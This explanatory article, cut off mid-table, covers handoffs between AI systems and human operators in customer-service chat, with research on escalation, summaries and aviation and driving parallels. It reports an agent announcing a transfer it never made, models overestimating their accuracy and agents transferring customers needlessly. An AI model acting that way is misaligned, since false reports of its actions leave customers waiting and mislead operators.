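# Handoffs between AI and human operators in a single conversation

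## What is a handoff, and who is speaking when AI and people share a reply?

When someone messages an airline, a bank or a clinic through a chat window, the replies may come from an AI system, an employee, or both in turn. A handoff is a change during the conversation in whether the AI or a person controls the next reply. Whoever controls the reply decides whether to send it and what it says. Some computer scientists use "handoff" more narrowly. *Time to Transfer* (2020), which tries to predict when a chatbot is failing, covers only transfers from chatbot to employee. The wider sense is more useful because conversations also return to the chatbot, sometimes more than once.

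The user is the person the conversation serves, such as a customer, patient or caller. The deploying organisation is the company or public body on whose behalf the replies are sent. Its human operator can read, edit, write or take over its side of the conversation. Contact centres call the operator an "agent", which is now confusing because the word also refers to AI software. *More Than a Bot* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) calls the combination of AI and employees behind one interface a "hybrid service agent". The single interface makes the subject difficult because the text in a chat window looks the same after a handoff, whereas a phone caller who is transferred hears a new voice.

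### Where the practice comes from

People were secretly writing replies for computers well before computers could produce their own. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes how Kelley built a program that kept appointment calendars and took instructions in ordinary English. In the first trials the program could not process language, so Kelley sat in another room, intercepted what participants typed and answered it himself, while they believed they were dealing with a machine. Fifteen people then used a partly built version, and he stepped in when it made mistakes. After each session he extended the program to handle the inputs it had failed on. Once he rarely had to step in, six more people used the program without his help. It handled 86 to 97 percent of their requests correctly, depending on the criterion.

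Participants knew that he was next door "keeping more or less of an eye on the printout", but not that he could reply or that a second terminal showed him their keystrokes. Researchers still use this method, called a "Wizard of Oz" experiment after the L. Frank Baum novel in which an ordinary man works a fearsome wizard from behind a curtain. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a trip with a supposed AI agent played by hidden humans. The researchers varied only how they described the agent beforehand, and participants rated it more highly when it was described as less competent.

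Contact centres began with human staff and added AI later. KLM (2016) announced a pilot in which an AI, trained on more than 60,000 of the airline's past questions and answers, suggested a reply for one of its 235 social media staff to review. The employee decided whether the reply was suitable, edited it if necessary and sent it. In December 2017 KLM let the AI answer the most common questions without an employee. KLM said this made it the first airline to combine staff and AI "in a single conversation" on Twitter, Messenger and WhatsApp. A typical conversation had five or six questions and answers, and those the AI could handle usually came at the beginning, so a passenger might start with the AI and finish with a person in the same thread.

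Knight (2026) reports in *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* that by September 2026 AI was widespread in customer service, but few firms had connected their systems, data and workflows across their contact centres. That is a problem for handoffs, which often have to cross from one system to another.

### An invented example

In an invented case, an airline customer opens a chat window and asks for a refund. The window shows "Assistant" above messages the AI sends by itself and "Maria" above messages that Maria, a human operator, sends.

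1. The AI answers.
2. The customer asks for a person.
3. The AI announces a transfer and writes a summary for Maria, which the customer does not see.
4. Maria writes her own reply.
5. The AI drafts a reply offering $420. Maria changes the sum to $240 and sends it.
6. The AI drafts a second reply. Maria sends it four seconds after it appears.
7. The AI resumes and confirms the refund.

The drafting tools in steps 5 and 6 of this sequence are ordinary products, and software for passing a conversation back and forth has existed for years.

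### Wording a message, sending it and answering for it

When two friends text each other, whoever writes a message also decides to send it and is responsible for it afterwards. Authorship, control and responsibility are separate things, but there is seldom any reason to notice when one person has all three.

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the "speaker" into an animator, who physically produces the words; an author, who chose the sentiments and the wording; and a principal, "someone who is committed to what the words say". Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, describes the principal as the party "socially responsible for what is said". Goffman granted that we normally expect one person to fill all three roles. But someone who reads a deposition aloud is animating another person's words, and a simultaneous interpreter may be translating a speech that the person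 at the podium is committed to but did not write.

Goffman's author and principal carry over to chat quite well, but his animator does not. In face-to-face talk, the speaker has normally also decided to speak, so Goffman had little need of a separate role for that decision. In a chat system, putting text on a screen is trivial, and someone who wrote none of it can decide to release it. It therefore helps to distinguish the drafter, who produced the first wording of a message, from the sender, who released it to the user. Maria is both in step 4, while in steps 5 and 6 the AI is the drafter and Maria is the sender.

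Step 5 is a blended message, worded partly by the AI and partly by the operator, while step 6 contains none of Maria's words. Both fit the definition that Hancock, Naaman and Levy give in *AI-Mediated Communication*, which is communication between people in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. Step 1 fits less well, because there the AI writes only on behalf of a company.

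Some platforms formally assign control of a conversation. Under Meta's *Handover Protocol*, which lets several programs share a business's incoming messages, a program can pass "thread control" to the inbox where staff reply, and the program with the primary role can take it back if the other is slow or unresponsive. Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference*, updated in October 2026, tells developers to start responding only when a notice arrives that control has passed to their program, including when the previous holder was Meta's own AI agent. Thread control shows whose turn it is to reply but not who writes the reply, because it belongs to a program. It is the same whether an operator types every word in the inbox or pastes in an AI draft.

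Who worded a message and who sent it do not determine who is responsible for it. The airline as a company neither worded nor sent the $240 offer, yet the offer was made on its behalf. Maria may have to explain the figure to her manager. Whether the customer can hold the airline to the offer is a question of liability, which the law does not settle by who typed it.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest case, shown in steps 2 and 3, the AI passes the conversation to a human operator. The customer may have asked for this, or the AI may have failed to understand them. From then on, the operator decides what to send.

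Control can also return to the AI, as in step 7. Meta's *Handover Protocol* describes this as routine, with the automated program getting the conversation back once the staff member has finished, unless the staff side requests more time. Users have less reason to notice a change in this direction because few will have asked for it. A customer who keeps thanking Maria after she has left is experiencing mode confusion, a false belief about whether a machine or a human is in control.

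In another arrangement, the AI drafts a reply and a person edits and sends it. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, requires staff to review and approve each reply that its "auto assist" tool suggests, and approved replies go out under the staff member's own name. Zendesk's *About auto assist* adds that customers "aren't aware" of the tool. The review can be very light. A related Zendesk feature suggests the first response to a new request, and staff can send a suitable suggestion immediately, unedited. Webex's *Respond with confidence using suggested responses* tells staff to check each suggestion carefully, then lets them edit it or send it directly. How often they do check is an empirical question, and psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

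Gnewuch and colleagues studied a real instance of the reverse case, in which a person writes under the bot's name. A multinational telecommunications company greeted customers on its website with "Lisa, an automated chatbot". For each message, the software estimated what the customer wanted. If its confidence was above 0.95, it sent a prepared answer. Otherwise the message went to an employee, who could confirm the software's best suggestion, edit it or write something new. Before the experiment, which ran for two weeks in February 2019, the company had not told customers that people were involved. During the experiment, some customers still received no disclosure that a human was taking part. When an employee stepped in, these customers saw only a message that Lisa was "looking for an answer".

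A more extreme case is the drive-through voice ordering system described in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). In the version Presto first deployed in September 2022, software turned speech into text, workers in places including the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and software turned the confirmation back into audio. In a more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, people still entered about 70 percent of orders. The case concerned what Presto had told investors, and the company settled without admitting or denying the findings. Presto used the same arrangement commercially that Kelley had used in his experiment, although Kelley was trying to remove himself from the process.

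Last, a person may watch the AI's conversation and step in only at times, as Kelley did with his half-built calendar. This case is hard to classify because watchers differ in how much they control. Every message in Kelley's set-up passed through his workstation, so he could stop a bad reply before the participant saw it, and letting a reply through was a kind of decision. A supervisor who reads the transcript a few seconds behind can affect only later messages. Both might describe themselves as "monitoring" the chat, but only Kelley controlled each message in the sense defined above.

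Real systems mix these arrangements. Lisa's employees sometimes approved the AI's words and sometimes wrote their own, and customers who weren't told about the employees saw the same chatbot either way.

### What the name on the screen leaves open

A speaker signal is anything that shows the user who is replying, such as a name above a message, a label, a notice, or even a tone. The signals in the refund example are honest by industry standards, but the customer still can't use them to tell three quite different messages apart.

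| Step | Who worded it | Who released it | Name the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | AI | Assistant |
| 3 (transfer notice) | AI | AI | Assistant |
| 4 | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| 5 | AI, except for the sum | Maria | Maria |
| 6 | AI | Maria | Maria |
| 7 | AI | AI | Assistant |

In step 5 Maria contributed only the $240 figure, the part of the message the customer cares about most. It would be odd to say that the AI made that offer or that Maria wrote the message. If the sentences around the figure misstate the refund rules, the mistake began with the AI. The customer also cannot tell whether $240 corrects the AI's error or whether Maria swapped two digits while typing. Finding out would require an oversight record, a stored account of who drafted, edited, approved and sent each message, and when.

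Step 6 is worse. Maria had control, because nothing would have gone out without her click. But four seconds, though long enough to read "Your refund is on its way", is far too short to read a paragraph of fare conditions. The speaker is the AI if speaking means choosing the words, or Maria if it means sending them, though she may not have read them.

People nonetheless seem to go by what they are told. To check their wording, Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people recordings of a mock chat with a hybrid service agent and asked how far they believed a human had been involved, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.46 when the chat contained no notice of human involvement and 6.17 when a notice appeared as an employee stepped in. The participants were paid to watch a video and were not real customers, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but the gap is very large.

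Sometimes the name on a reply is wrong. In *Copilot feedback*, a post on Zendesk's user forum, Premium11 (2024) reported that AI drafts had sometimes carried another staff member's signature, left over from earlier exchanges, instead of that of the person handling the request. This is one user's complaint, so it doesn't show how common the fault was. But a customer who received such a reply would have read a message that the AI wrote, one employee sent and a different employee appeared to have signed.

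## When should control change hands, and what has to pass with it?

The refund customer reached Maria by asking for a person. A conversation can also reach her because a fixed rule requires a handoff, because the AI signals that it cannot continue, or because a separate program predicts that the chat is about to fail. Real systems combine these triggers, but each can fail in its own way.

### Four triggers

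A request from the user is the easiest trigger to justify. For *Hybrid Service Recovery*, Poser, Singh and Bittner (2021) interviewed six people who handle customer inquiries or build chatbots, and drew five design principles from the interviews and earlier research. They then showed a scripted prototype to five other practitioners, who considered it mandatory that customers can ask for a person at any stage. One suggestion, however, was that customers should first have to supply some minimum information, such as a case number. Another was that a company short of staff should not offer the option, which would ease the staffing problem by leaving customers no way to ask for a person.

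Requests for a person can also come late. *Time to Transfer* includes a chat in which a shopper tried to find out how a "buy two get one free" offer worked. Expert labellers judged that the chatbot's third answer, the seventh utterance in the chat, already justified a transfer. The shopper got a person only after asking "Is any human here?" in the twelfth utterance.

A rule can trigger a handoff sooner. The prototype that Poser and colleagues built transferred the customer after three failed attempts, though two of the five reviewers thought three was too many. The group also rejected a time limit, because the length of a chat depends partly on how well the customer explains the problem. Rules are predictable and easy to check afterwards, but the software can only count failures it detects, so a chatbot that confidently gives three wrong answers may record no failures.

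The third trigger depends on the AI's estimate of its own chances. The 0.95 cut-off for Lisa, the telecommunications chatbot, was of this kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show where such a threshold should come from. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c_l the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while escalating costs c_l whatever happens. The AI should therefore escalate whenever p is below

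1 − c_l / c_w

If Maria's attention costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $50, the confidence threshold is 0.9, so an AI that is 85 percent sure should pass the conversation to her. The rule works only if the AI is right about 85 percent of the time when it is 85 percent sure.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model read how accurate a simple statistical rule was in such cases, made a prediction, and then chose to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time at an estimated accuracy of about 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano at about 91 percent. Without the accuracy information, the models' behaviour implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

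Instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. Training a smaller model on worked penalty calculations brought it to almost 100 percent, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Otherwise the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent. A customer-service chat doesn't state the accuracy, and the chance of success can change with every turn.

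Some designers therefore let the model propose a transfer but leave the decision to a fixed rule. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the routing software can signal a need for escalation, but a fixed policy determines whether to escalate based on the number of clarifications and earlier requests for a person. This should prevent accidental transfers, but it may force some users to ask twice.

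### Predicting failure turn by turn

Researchers call the fourth trigger machine-human chatting handoff, the name *Time to Transfer* gave the task. The program takes a conversation between a customer and a chatbot and labels each utterance from either side "normal" or "transferable", using only what came before it. "Transferable" means that a person should take over at that point.

The researchers collected 3,500 chats about clothing and 4,000 about makeup from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Experts marked an utterance as transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion. Repetition by either side could also count. About 19 percent of utterances were transferable, but more than nine in ten chats contained at least one. The sample therefore has few chats that needed no transfer, although the system must also learn to recognize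 those.

Their program looked for difficult language, such as rare words and long messages, for similarity to earlier utterances, and for emotion. To score it, the researchers devised a metric called Golden Transfer within Tolerance, because ordinary measures treat a transfer one utterance early as a complete miss. Suppose the program flags an utterance at position p and the experts marked one at position q. With Δ = p − q, the flag earns

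s(Δ) = exp[ −Δ² / (2T² × (1 − λ × sgn Δ)) ]

T is the tolerance, which the researchers set at 1, 2 or 3 utterances. The term sgn Δ is −1 for an early flag, 0 for an exact one and +1 for a late one. The weight λ lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value punishes late transfers more than early ones. (The published formula also adds an infinitesimal amount to T, which makes no difference here.)

If the experts marked several utterances, each flag gets its best available score, and the conversation's score is the average over all flags. A conversation scores 1 if it has no marks and no flags, and 0 if it has only marks or only flags.

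Take an invented chat in which the experts marked only the sixth utterance. One program transfers at the fifth and another at the eighth.

| Setting | One utterance early | Two utterances late |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, λ = 0 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| T = 2, λ = 0 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| T = 3, λ = 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| T = 2, λ = −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

In the second row, for instance, the late transfer has Δ = 2, so its score is exp(−4/8), or 0.61. The last two rows show how much the results depend on λ. The deploying organisation has to set λ by deciding how much of its users' patience an hour of staff time is worth, since this can't be determined by experiment.

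Worse, the formula leaves out marked utterances that the program missed. If the experts marked utterances 3 and 9 and the program flagged only 9, the score is a perfect 1, although the customer spent six more utterances with a failing chatbot. This could easily happen, because the chats that needed a transfer contained about two marked utterances each. The researchers also report F1, a standard score that does penalise misses. On the clothing chats, their program scored 67.2 percent on F1 and 72.8 percent on the formula with T = 1, while the best rival scored 61.8 and 66.4 percent.

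Two later systems improved on these results, though both predate today's language-model agents and are mainly of historical interest. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one network to predict both the transfer point and the customer's final satisfaction. In their data, chats with later transfer points tended to get lower ratings. On two other collections of Taobao chats, one about clothes and one about makeup, the joint model scored 78.4 and 75.1 percent at T = 1, compared with 74.2 and 73.3 percent for the program from *Time to Transfer*.

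*Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) added to the joint model an estimate of the user's state, built from the emotion in successive utterances, and a penalty for staff cost. Together, these raised the model's scores from 75.8 to 79.6 percent and from 74.9 to 79.4. The starting scores came from the team's own rerun of the joint model, which did worse than the original paper reported. That paper gave 78.4 for clothes, only 1.2 points below the new 79.6.

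The researchers also added only the cost penalty to the *Time to Transfer* program. Needless transfers then fell from 59.0 to 53.4 percent of its errors on the clothing chats, and from 56.6 to 54.2 percent on the makeup chats. This drop does not necessarily mean the program saved staff time, because the percentage also falls when a program misses more of the transfers that users need.

### When the agent decides for itself

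A language-model agent can now decide to hand a conversation to a human by calling a transfer tool, just as it might call a tool to look up a booking. Much of the evidence comes from tau-bench, a set of simulated support tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent must solve the problem while following a written policy (*J-tau*, 2026).

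*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reports 240 simulated conversations in which agents transferred customers to a person too often, especially when the customer was impatient or wanted an unavailable service. The researchers then removed the transfer tool, along with eight scenarios in which using it was correct, because they wanted to measure more general skills. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their main results don't cover the decision to transfer.

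Other tests suggest that needless transfers are a smaller part of the problem. GPT-5-mini failed 11 of 20 phone-support tasks in one trial, and *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) attributes one of those failures to a premature transfer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives simulated customers realistic emotions, includes transferring "without cause" among the faults it counts. Missing or extra actions made up 25 to 36 percent of faults, incomplete solutions 20 to 29 percent and wrong tool calls 14 to 27 percent, depending on the kind of task. The remainder included wrong transfers and several other faults, such as policy breaches and invented information.

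Researchers disagree about what counts as a wrong transfer. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place, and then demands a supervisor. The agent transfers the customer, which the paper calls an unhelpful surrender. The review instructions in *MemComposer* (2026), however, allow a transfer when the customer insists on a supervisor. The practitioners whom Poser and colleagues consulted would presumably agree with *MemComposer*. The answer depends on whether the company's policy treats a request for a person as sufficient grounds for a transfer. *J-tau* adds that some tau-bench tasks are unsolvable, and in those, handing over to a person may be the agent's most sensible option.

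*MemComposer* also describes a failure much worse than an unnecessary transfer: a "fake transfer", in which the agent tells the customer that a person is taking over but never calls the transfer tool. The customer then waits for someone who was never notified. A transcript alone would not reveal this, because the announcement reads the same whether or not the agent called the tool.

A more specialised system did better. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that, for an agent that questions customers and routes them to help, more than 90 percent of transfers were justified (precision) and the agent made more than 90 percent of the transfers it should have made (recall). The paper's main gain in classification accuracy came from synthetic scenarios, so the handoff figures may not hold for real customers.

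### Too early or too late

An early transfer can waste staff time on a problem the AI would have solved, while a late one leaves the user stuck with a system that can't help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence on this trade-off. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise an AI that handled some standard issues. Software monitored the AI's chats for user frustration and for requests beyond the AI's abilities. Supervisors could also step in on their own judgement, which none of the four triggers above quite covers. A supervisor who took over a chat then finished it.

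For the standard issues, the AI shortened chats and had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided the AI's chats by trigger and compared each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start.

| What ended the AI's control | Share of AI chats | Length | Rating | Customers returning within 7 days |
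|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nothing, the AI finished | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of chat length directly as percentages, for example 40.8 in the second row. The table converts them properly.)

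The transfers for frustration came later in the chat than the others and had the worst outcomes. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters. They also found that workers put less effort into these chats, taking less initiative and sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after transfers for technical reasons. The researchers suggest that the workers thought the chats were already lost. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid by the chat, so a long exchange with an angry customer earned workers no more than a quick answer.

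I would be cautious about the conclusion on timing, however.

The AI was randomly assigned to workers, but the timing of transfers was not random. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the tone of the customer's first message. But a chat entered the second row only if it later went badly, while its match may have gone well. Some of the gap must therefore come from harder conversations, and the data cannot show how much. Supervisors also chose which chats to rescue and may have picked those that looked recoverable.

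The table suggests that fewer transfers are not always better. Customers whom the AI served alone had the quickest chats but gave ratings 0.86 lower. But staff time is also worth more than it costs the employer, because an employee who takes over a chat the AI could have finished has less attention for other customers. Workers who had the AI received slightly higher ratings, by 0.09, in the chats they handled entirely themselves, and they switched away from those chats less often.

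The cost rule from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju is a sensible way to decide individual cases. The AI can make another attempt at a question about opening hours, because a wrong answer does little harm and is easy to correct. A disputed refund should go to a person sooner. Staff time is also scarcer when the queue is long, so a threshold that suits a quiet morning may be wrong on the busiest shopping day.

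### What the receiver needs

A well-timed transfer can still fail if Maria has to start again. She needs six things, which the refund case illustrates.

| What must pass | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| The request | A refund, and for which booking |
| Facts established | Who the customer is, the fare type, who cancelled |
| Promises made | Any sum or deadline the AI has mentioned |
| Actions taken or pending | Whether a refund is already in progress |
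| The user's state | Calm, confused, angry or short of time |
| The reason for transfer | The customer asked for a person |

The five principles from Poser and colleagues cover how the AI gathers this information and passes it on. The AI should follow the context of the conversation, and it should identify the type of inquiry so it can ask suitable questions. It should admit when it doesn't understand and let the customer switch to a person at any time. It should start a transfer itself when it reaches a set limit. It should also give the employee a clear, structured summary that draws on the conversation and the company's databases.

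Their prototype showed the customer's identity, the type and content of the inquiry, the number of attempts so far, a recommendation, the conversation with keywords, and past records. The reviewers found this useful, but they were judging a scripted demonstration and had no customer waiting. The display also had no separate place for promises. Maria could find a promised $420 by reading the whole conversation, but the summary is meant to spare her that.

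Companies may not notice when context goes missing. TechTargetジャパン's *「また同じ説明か」* ("The same explanation again?", 2026) reports a survey by Twilio, which sells communication software and so has an interest in the problem. Among 34 Japanese business leaders, 83 percent said their chatbot recognised returning customers and could refer to past exchanges. Among 351 Japanese consumers, 54 percent said they had needed to repeat information to a chatbot. The two groups were not describing the same companies, and consumers were asked about repeating information to the chatbot, not to the person who took over. The survey is still relevant to handoffs because a chatbot that has lost information is unlikely to be able to pass it on.

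Even a complete summary may go unread. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) examined the documentation of three products. Microsoft Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email history. None of the documentation describes a test of whether the receiving employee has understood. Zhu and colleagues propose one in which the receiver explains the situation, applies the relevant knowledge and identifies open questions. They acknowledge that the test takes time and that repeating something back doesn't prove full understanding.

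Hospitals have tried something similar with I-PASS, a routine for doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that after nine children's hospitals introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The study covered 10,740 admissions, and spoken handoffs took about as long as before.

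The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, without a randomised control group. The programme also included training and other measures besides the five steps, so the results cannot show how much the final step contributed. Doctors on a ward can also question each other, whereas Maria may be reading a summary with three other chats open. But she could use the final step with little effort by making it her first message: "You'd like a refund for the cancelled Tuesday flight, and you've already sent the receipt. Is that right?" The customer can then correct a faulty summary before Maria acts on it.

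### Giving the conversation back

Far less research covers handing control back to the AI. *Time to Transfer* mentions a "reverse-handoff" only as future work, for cases where the chatbot is confident it can continue. The Alibaba experiment offers no evidence either, because the worker always finished the chat.

The AI needs the same six things as Maria, but it has fewer ways to detect that one is missing. If the software stores the AI's $420 draft instead of the $240 offer that Maria sent, the AI may resume and confirm the wrong sum. It needs the text the customer received and a clear sign that Maria's figure replaces its own. It also needs a record of anything Maria did outside the chat, such as a phone call or an exception she got from her manager. A further problem is whether a model can continue sensibly from turns it did not write.

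If three failed attempts triggered the first transfer and nobody resets the count, the AI could hand the customer straight back to Maria. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a system that clears its counters when the topic of the conversation changes. It also makes sense to reset the count when a person returns the conversation to the AI, although the record should keep the old count.

It is less obvious who should decide. Maria knows what she has settled, so she is the natural person to hand the conversation back to the AI, but a busy employee has a reason to do so too soon. A timer can return a forgotten customer to the AI, and Meta's protocol allows for that, but it can also put the AI back in charge while Maria is checking a fare rule. Letting the AI decide based on its own confidence brings back the problem of overconfident models. The customer in the refund case asked for a person, and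 that request still stands after Maria's last message. The simplest safeguard is for Maria to tell the customer that the assistant will handle the confirmation, and to ask whether they need anything else from her first.

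## What do cockpits and automated cars show about changing control?

If Maria hands the refund conversation back to the AI without telling anyone, the worst likely result is a confused customer. An unannounced handoff in an aircraft or a car can kill people, so regulators have set out how control should change hands there, and researchers have measured what happens when a handoff goes wrong.

### Three sentences between pilots

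A training aircraft has two sets of controls, so the instructor and the student can both be flying it, or each can assume that the other is. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about who had control. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a three-step exchange:

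1. Offer: the instructor says, "You have the flight controls."
2. Acceptance: the student says, "I have the flight controls."
3. Confirmation: the instructor says again, "You have the flight controls."

The FAA's one stated reason for the procedure is that nobody should ever doubt who is flying, but each step also prevents a particular mistake. A pilot who lets go without first offering control may leave nobody flying the aircraft. The acceptance shows that the other pilot has heard and agreed, and the first pilot has to keep flying until it comes. The confirmation shows the new pilot that the first one heard the acceptance and isn't still trying to fly. The FAA also recommends a visual check, since people can say the words without having their hands on the controls.

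Two people flying at once is also a problem. In *You have the flight controls*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association, an instructor describes a candidate on a practical exam whose hands and feet crept back to the controls while the instructor was setting up a manoeuvre. The candidate never completely let go, and the exam ended badly for him.

The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* tells instructors who see danger to take the controls when necessary, without waiting for an offer, and calmly announce that they have them. So one person can change who is in control without the other's agreement, but must announce the change. The handbook also advises instructors to explain the exchange before the flight and teach it from the start of training, so that it becomes a habit.

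### The Interflug incident

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot can't discuss the handoff with it. The pilot has to rely on switches, displays and the feel of the controls, and can misread them. Such a misreading nearly destroyed an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug on 11 February 1991, as it approached Moscow on autopilot. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a study of a later crash, describes the sequence of events.

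1. Air traffic control told the crew to abandon the landing. They selected "go-around" mode, in which the autopilot climbs away from the runway.
2. The pilot wanted a shallower climb and pushed the control column forward. This moved the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail, in the nose-down direction.
3. The autopilot was still engaged. It compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of the elevators, in the nose-up direction.
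4. At about 1,500 feet the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude. The crew were still pushing, and in this mode the push disconnected the autopilot. The stabiliser stayed where it was.
5. With the engines at high thrust, the nose rose to about 88 degrees, almost vertical. The speed fell to 30 knots and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift.
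6. It dived to about 1,400 feet, climbed steeply and stalled again. This happened four times. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged.
7. The crew reduced thrust and, without intending to, operated the switch that moved the stabiliser back. They regained control at about 8,700 feet, and everyone survived.

At first the pilots were fighting an autopilot they had not disconnected, and later they blamed it when it was already off. The second error is a clear case of mode confusion. The aircraft's design made both errors easier to make. According to the FAA, on the closely related A300, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the landing and go-around modes. In those modes, the same push gave the pilot only partial control, because it could override the autopilot on the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the stabiliser.

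Three years later a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya in much the same way, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls in go-around mode. Airbus had labelled the change "recommended", and the airline had put off installing it. After the crash the French and American authorities made it compulsory.

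Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how trained pilots lose track of such systems. For a 1994 paper, they put airline pilots through a simulated flight with events designed to test how well they understood the flight management computer and could follow what it was doing. The pilots could operate it in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual situations when time was short.

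In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that automation had changed the typical mode error. A simple device changes mode only when someone switches it, and the usual mistake is an action that would have been right in another mode, like typing a password with caps lock on. An advanced autopilot can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or limit, so the pilot may be wrong about the mode without having touched anything. The usual mistake is then failing to notice the change and step in.

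Chat software can change mode by itself too. If a program reclaims a conversation under Meta's protocol, Maria could be typing a reply after she has lost control of the conversation. The Airbus modification suggests that an operator's action should either take control completely or visibly fail. Once Maria starts typing, the software could block the AI from sending anything, or it could tell her that the AI has control and ask if she wants to take over. It should not let both of them send, because the customer may then get one offer of $240 and another of $420.

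### Why watching is poor preparation

At Nagoya the captain took the controls from the first officer at about 500 feet. He had been following the approach and had noticed the first officer accidentally trigger go-around mode, which started the trouble. But he didn't know the stabiliser's position, and the force on the column surprised him.

People who have been supervising automation are worse at taking over a task than people who have been doing it themselves, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Attention drifts when little happens, and skills fade without practice. Watching also gives less feedback than steering, so an observer has to work out how the vehicle is responding, which someone who has been steering already knows.

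In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people did a navigation task with a computer adviser that later failed. Those who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost track of the situation because they had shifted from active to passive processing, and found that the loss depended heavily on how much control people had kept. In a driving experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues found that people taking over from automation did worse than people who had been driving all along.

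Some drivers are better than others at taking over from an automated car. *Highly automated driving* examined which abilities predicted a collision during a takeover. Working memory was the strongest predictor, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience, which makes sense if the driver has to work out what is happening on the road in a few seconds. Less intuitively, drivers with stronger inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, were more likely to crash.

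Something similar may have slowed the workers who took over chats in the Alibaba experiment, though harder conversations could also explain the delay. Unlike a driver, Maria can recover what she missed if she takes the time to read the conversation, which is still on her screen.

### How long drivers need

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers with no emergency. The 26 drivers either watched the automated system or read a newspaper until the system prompted them to take control. They were aged 20 to 52, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 in the longest. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The researchers advised designers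 to plan for the range of drivers and not only for the average one, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

A much larger analysis supports that advice. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analyzed 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them done in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a recent review, reports that these averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Each figure is an average over a group of drivers, so individual times must have varied even more. Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation, which measures how widely times vary, rises with the mean, so a situation that slows the average driver tends to make some drivers very slow.

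"Taking over" can mean different things. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* recorded 540 takeovers and separately timed how long drivers took to react by pressing a button and how long they then took to regain control of the vehicle. The table shows those results beside two of the extremes Zhang and colleagues mention.

| What drivers did | Mean | Spread |
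|---|---|---|
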